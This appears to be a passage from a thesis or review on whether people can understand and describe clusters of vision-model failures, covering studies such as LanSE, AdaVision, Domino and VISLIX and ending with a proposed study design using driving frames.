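De Vita and colleagues mention two disadvantages for the participants. CIFAR-10 images measure only 32 by 32 pixels, and people in a pilot study found it hard to make out their content. The network had also learned from the whole training set, while participants saw 15 examples per cluster.

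The study left out the Udacity driving frames because De Vita and colleagues judged the differences between them too subtle for people to group consistently. The frames are highly compressed and mostly show the road ahead. Yet TopoMap's network separated the clusters of these frames better than any others, so a high score from the network can't replace a human test on driving frames.

### Putting a group into words

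To test whether people can say what images have in common, researchers have to evaluate descriptions. Tang, Lagzian and colleagues (2025) evaluated them on a large scale in *Human-like Content Analysis for Generative AI with Language-Grounded Sparse Encoders*. Their tool, LanSE, finds visual patterns with methods that include sparse autoencoders, the technique Gagvani and colleagues applied to a driving model. A multimodal model then describes each pattern in words. LanSE kept only the 5,309 patterns whose descriptions were more than 80% accurate.

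Four annotators each judged 2,790 pairs of a description and an image that had activated the described pattern, and found that the description matched in 93.2% of cases. The images came from image generators and included no driving data. In a version for chest X-rays, two radiologists agreed with the descriptions only 74% of the time, so a high score on general images may not carry over to a specialised field.

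Vague descriptions also score well under this method. One pattern's description is "Depiction of human figures and interactions in various settings", which fits almost any picture of people. The annotators saw only images that had activated the pattern, so a description's score didn't drop if it also fit thousands of other images. For a driving map, "a road with vehicles" would score nearly 100% but give an engineer no useful information.

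The annotators agreed with each other 85.93% of the time, which sounds high but may not be. If two people each say yes to 93.2% of the pairs, independently of what they see, they will agree on

0.932² + 0.068² ≈ 87%

of them. If the reported figure is the average for pairs of annotators, their agreement was no better than chance. If it means that all four agreed, chance would give about 75%, and they did somewhat better.

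People in the LanSE study only had to accept or reject a description. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 people 40 slices from two slice discovery algorithms and had them come up with their own hypotheses about where an object detector fails. These algorithms look for slices, which are sets of images that share a property and on which a model does badly.

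The algorithms helped somewhat compared with a naive baseline, but different people formed different hypotheses from the same slice. A team that gives each cluster to a single engineer will therefore miss the other possible descriptions. Johnson and colleagues suggest using such disagreement to consider a wider range of possible errors.

### When a good description predicts few failures

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* also reports that a description can match most of the images in a slice even though the model does not underperform on all images that fit the description. Suppose a slice contains 20 images of cyclists whom a detector missed at dusk, and an engineer describes it as "cyclists". The description fits all 20 images, but the detector may find nearly every cyclist in daylight. Johnson and colleagues therefore warn against judging an algorithm by how many images in a slice match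 a common description.

A better check is to collect new images that fit the description and see how often the model fails on them. Gao, Ilharco and colleagues did this in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* to compare Domino with their own tool, AdaVision. Domino clusters a classifier's errors and captions the clusters automatically, while with AdaVision a person searches for failures and describes the pattern.

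The researchers tested two classifiers on six kinds of everyday object, such as bananas and brooms. Each method supplied 30 descriptions. For each description, they searched LAION-5B, a collection of five billion web images with text, and labelled the first 50 images that fitted it. They excluded images that AdaVision's users had already seen.

| Source of the description | Failure rate, ViT-H/14 | Failure rate, ResNet-50 |
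|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, such as "a photo of banana" | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, captions written with BERT | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, captions written with OFA | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

Domino's figures exclude captions that made no sense or did not mention the object, which were 62% of those from BERT and 33% of those from OFA. One of the remaining captions clearly described a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom, but ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of new images that matched it. That is still well above the 1.3% average for plain prompts, so the caption described a situation in which the classifier was more likely to fail, but it did not identify the cause.

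The comparison is somewhat unfair to Domino. AdaVision's users had searched LAION-5B, which also supplied the new test images, while Domino worked from errors in ImageNet's much smaller validation set. Gao and colleagues also selected, for each object, the five AdaVision descriptions with the most failures. Still, the comparison shows that a readable caption does not guarantee a high failure rate.

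Even a high failure rate on new images doesn't establish the cause. For that, a tester still needs controlled edits of the named property.

### Plausible causes

People can also judge whether an explanation of an error sounds right. Zohdinasab's thesis reports such a study with software engineering researchers, who filled in 29 questionnaires about digits and 19 about film reviews. Each questionnaire had ten questions, each showing one input that a classifier had misclassified and three possible explanations. One explanation gave the input's values for hand-made features like DeepHyperion's, such as a digit's boldness and slant. The other two came from Integrated Gradients and LIME, which highlight the pixels or words that influenced the classifier. Participants could select any number of explanations, or none.

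| Explanation selected | Digits (290 answers) | Film reviews (190 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature values | 24% | 39% |
| Integrated Gradients | 30% | 66% |
| LIME | 22% | 31% |
| None | 37% | 13% |

Participants found no explanation useful in 28% of cases overall, but the rate differed greatly between images and text. For one digit, 17 of the 29 participants rejected every explanation. For another, 23 chose Integrated Gradients, which highlighted the pixels that made the top of a 5 look like a 9.

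These results don't directly test learned features, since the feature values came from metrics that people had defined. Participants also saw only one image at a time, and seeing a group of similar failures might have made the pattern clearer. They judged plausibility, with no correct answer to compare against. For example, a closed loop at the top of a 5 is a believable reason for the classifier to read it as a 9, but nobody removed the loop to see whether the classifier would then read a 5.

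### Experts at work on detector errors

Engineers who test driving systems know more about the likely causes of errors than crowdworkers do. Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025) recruited six of them to evaluate *VISLIX*, a tool for exploring the errors of object detectors. All six worked on driver assistance or autonomous driving, and they had an average of 6.7 years of experience. But the images were everyday photographs from PASCAL, a public collection, and the detectors looked for cars, people, chairs and dogs.

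VISLIX computes an embedding of each wrongly detected or missed object together with its surroundings, then clusters these embeddings. A language model generates questions about individual errors for a vision-language model and summarises the answers for each cluster. Three of the six experts explored the car and person detectors for 30 minutes, thinking aloud, and then rated the explanations for the other two detectors. The other three did the same with the two pairs of detectors swapped.

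The experts could make sense of many clusters. All those who saw one car cluster recognised that it came from airports, where the detector confused trucks and aircraft with cars. One expert added that in some of these apparent errors, the detector had correctly found a car that the labeller had missed. An engineer who accepted the generated explanation without looking at the images would have tried to fix the detector for these correct detections too.

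An expert also noticed a dense region of errors that VISLIX had not marked as a cluster. The expert selected it by hand and found many people with horses, often with the rider partly hidden.

Two experts said the generated explanations were superficial and could miss the specific reason for an error. The *VISLIX* evaluation includes clear mistakes in the explanations. One attributed a cluster of errors to the dog detector mistaking towels and pillows for parts of a dog, when the more likely problem was that only part of the dog was visible or detected. The explanation for another cluster left out that the supposed chairs were tiny in the image.

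One expert used VISLIX to test whether snow harms car detection, searching for cars in snowy weather and keeping 13 errors: five false detections and eight missed cars. VISLIX reported a precision (the share of detections that were correct) of 0.38 and a recall (the share of real cars that the detector found) of 0.27, compared with 0.80 and 0.78 for the whole set of car images. The snow figures imply only three correct detections, since 3/(3 + 5) = 0.38 and 3/(3 + 8) = 0.27.

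The search makes this evidence against the detector look stronger than it is. VISLIX searches explanations of errors, which correct detections don't have. It adds a correct detection to a group only if its embedding is very close to that of one of the errors, so it could easily leave out a snowy picture in which the detector found every car. A fair test would collect all the snowy pictures without knowing the outcomes, then count the errors.

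### Which protocols could suit driving?

AdaVision avoids part of this problem because its search covers successes as well as failures. The user works in a loop:

1. Describe a group of images in words, such as "stop sign".
2. The tool retrieves images that fit, using CLIP, a model that computes comparable embeddings for text and images.
3. Run the model under test, and mark a few results as correct, wrong or off topic.
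4. The tool blends the embeddings of up to three on-topic images, preferably failures, with the embedding of the text, and retrieves more.
5. Refine the description as a pattern emerges, and repeat.

If *q*ᵢ is the blended embedding of the images and *q*ₜ that of the text, the new search starts from

*q* = [sin((1 − *λ*)*α*) *q*ᵢ + sin(*λα*) *q*ₜ] / sin *α*,

where *α* is the angle between the two and *λ* is a random number from 0 to 1. With *λ* near 0 the search looks for images like the failures, and with *λ* near 1 it follows the words.

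Gao and colleagues had 40 people who had studied machine learning or a related field use AdaVision. Sixteen of them tested Google's Cloud Vision detector on bicycles and stop signs, two objects that matter for driving, though in web photographs rather than footage from a car. Each person had 15 to 20 minutes with AdaVision and the same with a version that searched only by text. Across the study's three tasks, people found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision. One of these failures was that the detector misses stop signs and bicycles partly covered by snow.

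A driving team could replace the web images with its own recordings. The loop would work well for an object detector, because anyone can see a stop sign that it missed. It would not work directly for a steering network, because a person can't tell from a frame whether an angle of 4° should have been 6°. To mark failures, the tool would need reference steering angles from the recordings or a simulator. CLIP also handles complicated descriptions badly, so it could be hard to find images of, say, a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van.

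AdaVision's users created their own groups, so the study doesn't show whether people understand groups that an algorithm found. VISLIX comes closer to testing this and had the right kind of participants, but its study didn't compare them with experts working without the tool. LanSE's annotation task is the easiest to scale up, because each judgement concerns one image and one sentence. To be useful for driving, the task would have to include images from outside the group.

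### A study with driving frames

A study of learned groups on driving data could combine these protocols. It would need a steering network, recordings from many separate drives, and about 24 groups from a tool such as TopoMap. Half the groups should have more failures than their mix of speeds and turns would predict, and half should have an ordinary failure rate. Participants should not know which are which, because anyone who knows a group contains failures will look for something wrong with the pictures.

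Each group would go through the following steps:

1. **Looking alike.** Participants compare four frames from the group with four from neighbouring groups. Every frame comes from a different drive, and the two sets match in speed and steering. "No difference" remains a possible answer. The researchers repeat the comparison with groups formed only by average colour and brightness, which learned groups ought to beat.
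2. **Sorting.** Participants see 15 frames from each of two neighbouring groups and sort 20 new frames from drives that the grouping tool has not used. A person who guesses gets 15 or more right only about 2% of the time.
3. **Describing.** Five engineers independently write one sentence about each group. Other people, who have never seen the groups, receive only a sentence and decide which new frames fit it.
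4. **Finding the cause.** The researchers collect fresh frames that fit the sentence and others that don't, again with matching speed and steering, and compare failure rates. They then add or remove the property in individual frames, with a control edit for each.

For the describing step, the score should reward sentences that fit the group and exclude its neighbours. A simple choice is

½(*a* + *r*),

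where *a* is the share of the group's frames that people accept and *r* is the share of neighbouring frames that they reject. The table gives two invented descriptions of one group, each tested on 20 frames from the group and 20 from its neighbours.

| Description | Group frames accepted | Neighbouring frames rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A road in sunlight | 19 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 0.60 |
| Long shadows across the lane | 16 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 0.83 |

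LanSE's measure would rank the first sentence higher, at 95% to 80%. The combined score ranks the second higher, which is the one an engineer could act on. A sentence that fits every frame gets a combined score of 0.5, the same as guessing.

The last step needs the most data. The researchers would need about 200 frames of each kind for every description to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 10% and 20%. If the edited frames confirm that a property causes failures, simulating a drive with and without that property would show whether it makes the car leave its lane.

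Groups that fail the first step should still go through the sorting and describing steps, because keeping only groups that look alike at a glance would exclude the most useful ones. For example, frames that share only a worn lane line may look no more alike than random frames, yet an engineer might spot the line and describe it correctly.

De Vita and colleagues may be right that people can't see the differences between compressed driving frames. The researchers should enlarge the frames but keep the resolution the network receives, because a detail visible only in the original recording can't explain the network's error. If people still sort no better than chance, the researchers could show them the average image of each group, which might reveal a difference in brightness or road position that is hard to see in single frames.

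Finally, a few groups should have a known cause. The researchers could train a copy of the network on wrong steering angles for frames with worn lane lines, much as Speth and colleagues mislabelled bright traffic signs, and include the groups in which that copy fails most. They could then check the engineers' descriptions of those groups against the known cause. If several engineers wrote "shadows" when the cause was worn lane lines, the researchers would know to test the descriptions of the other groups before trusting them.
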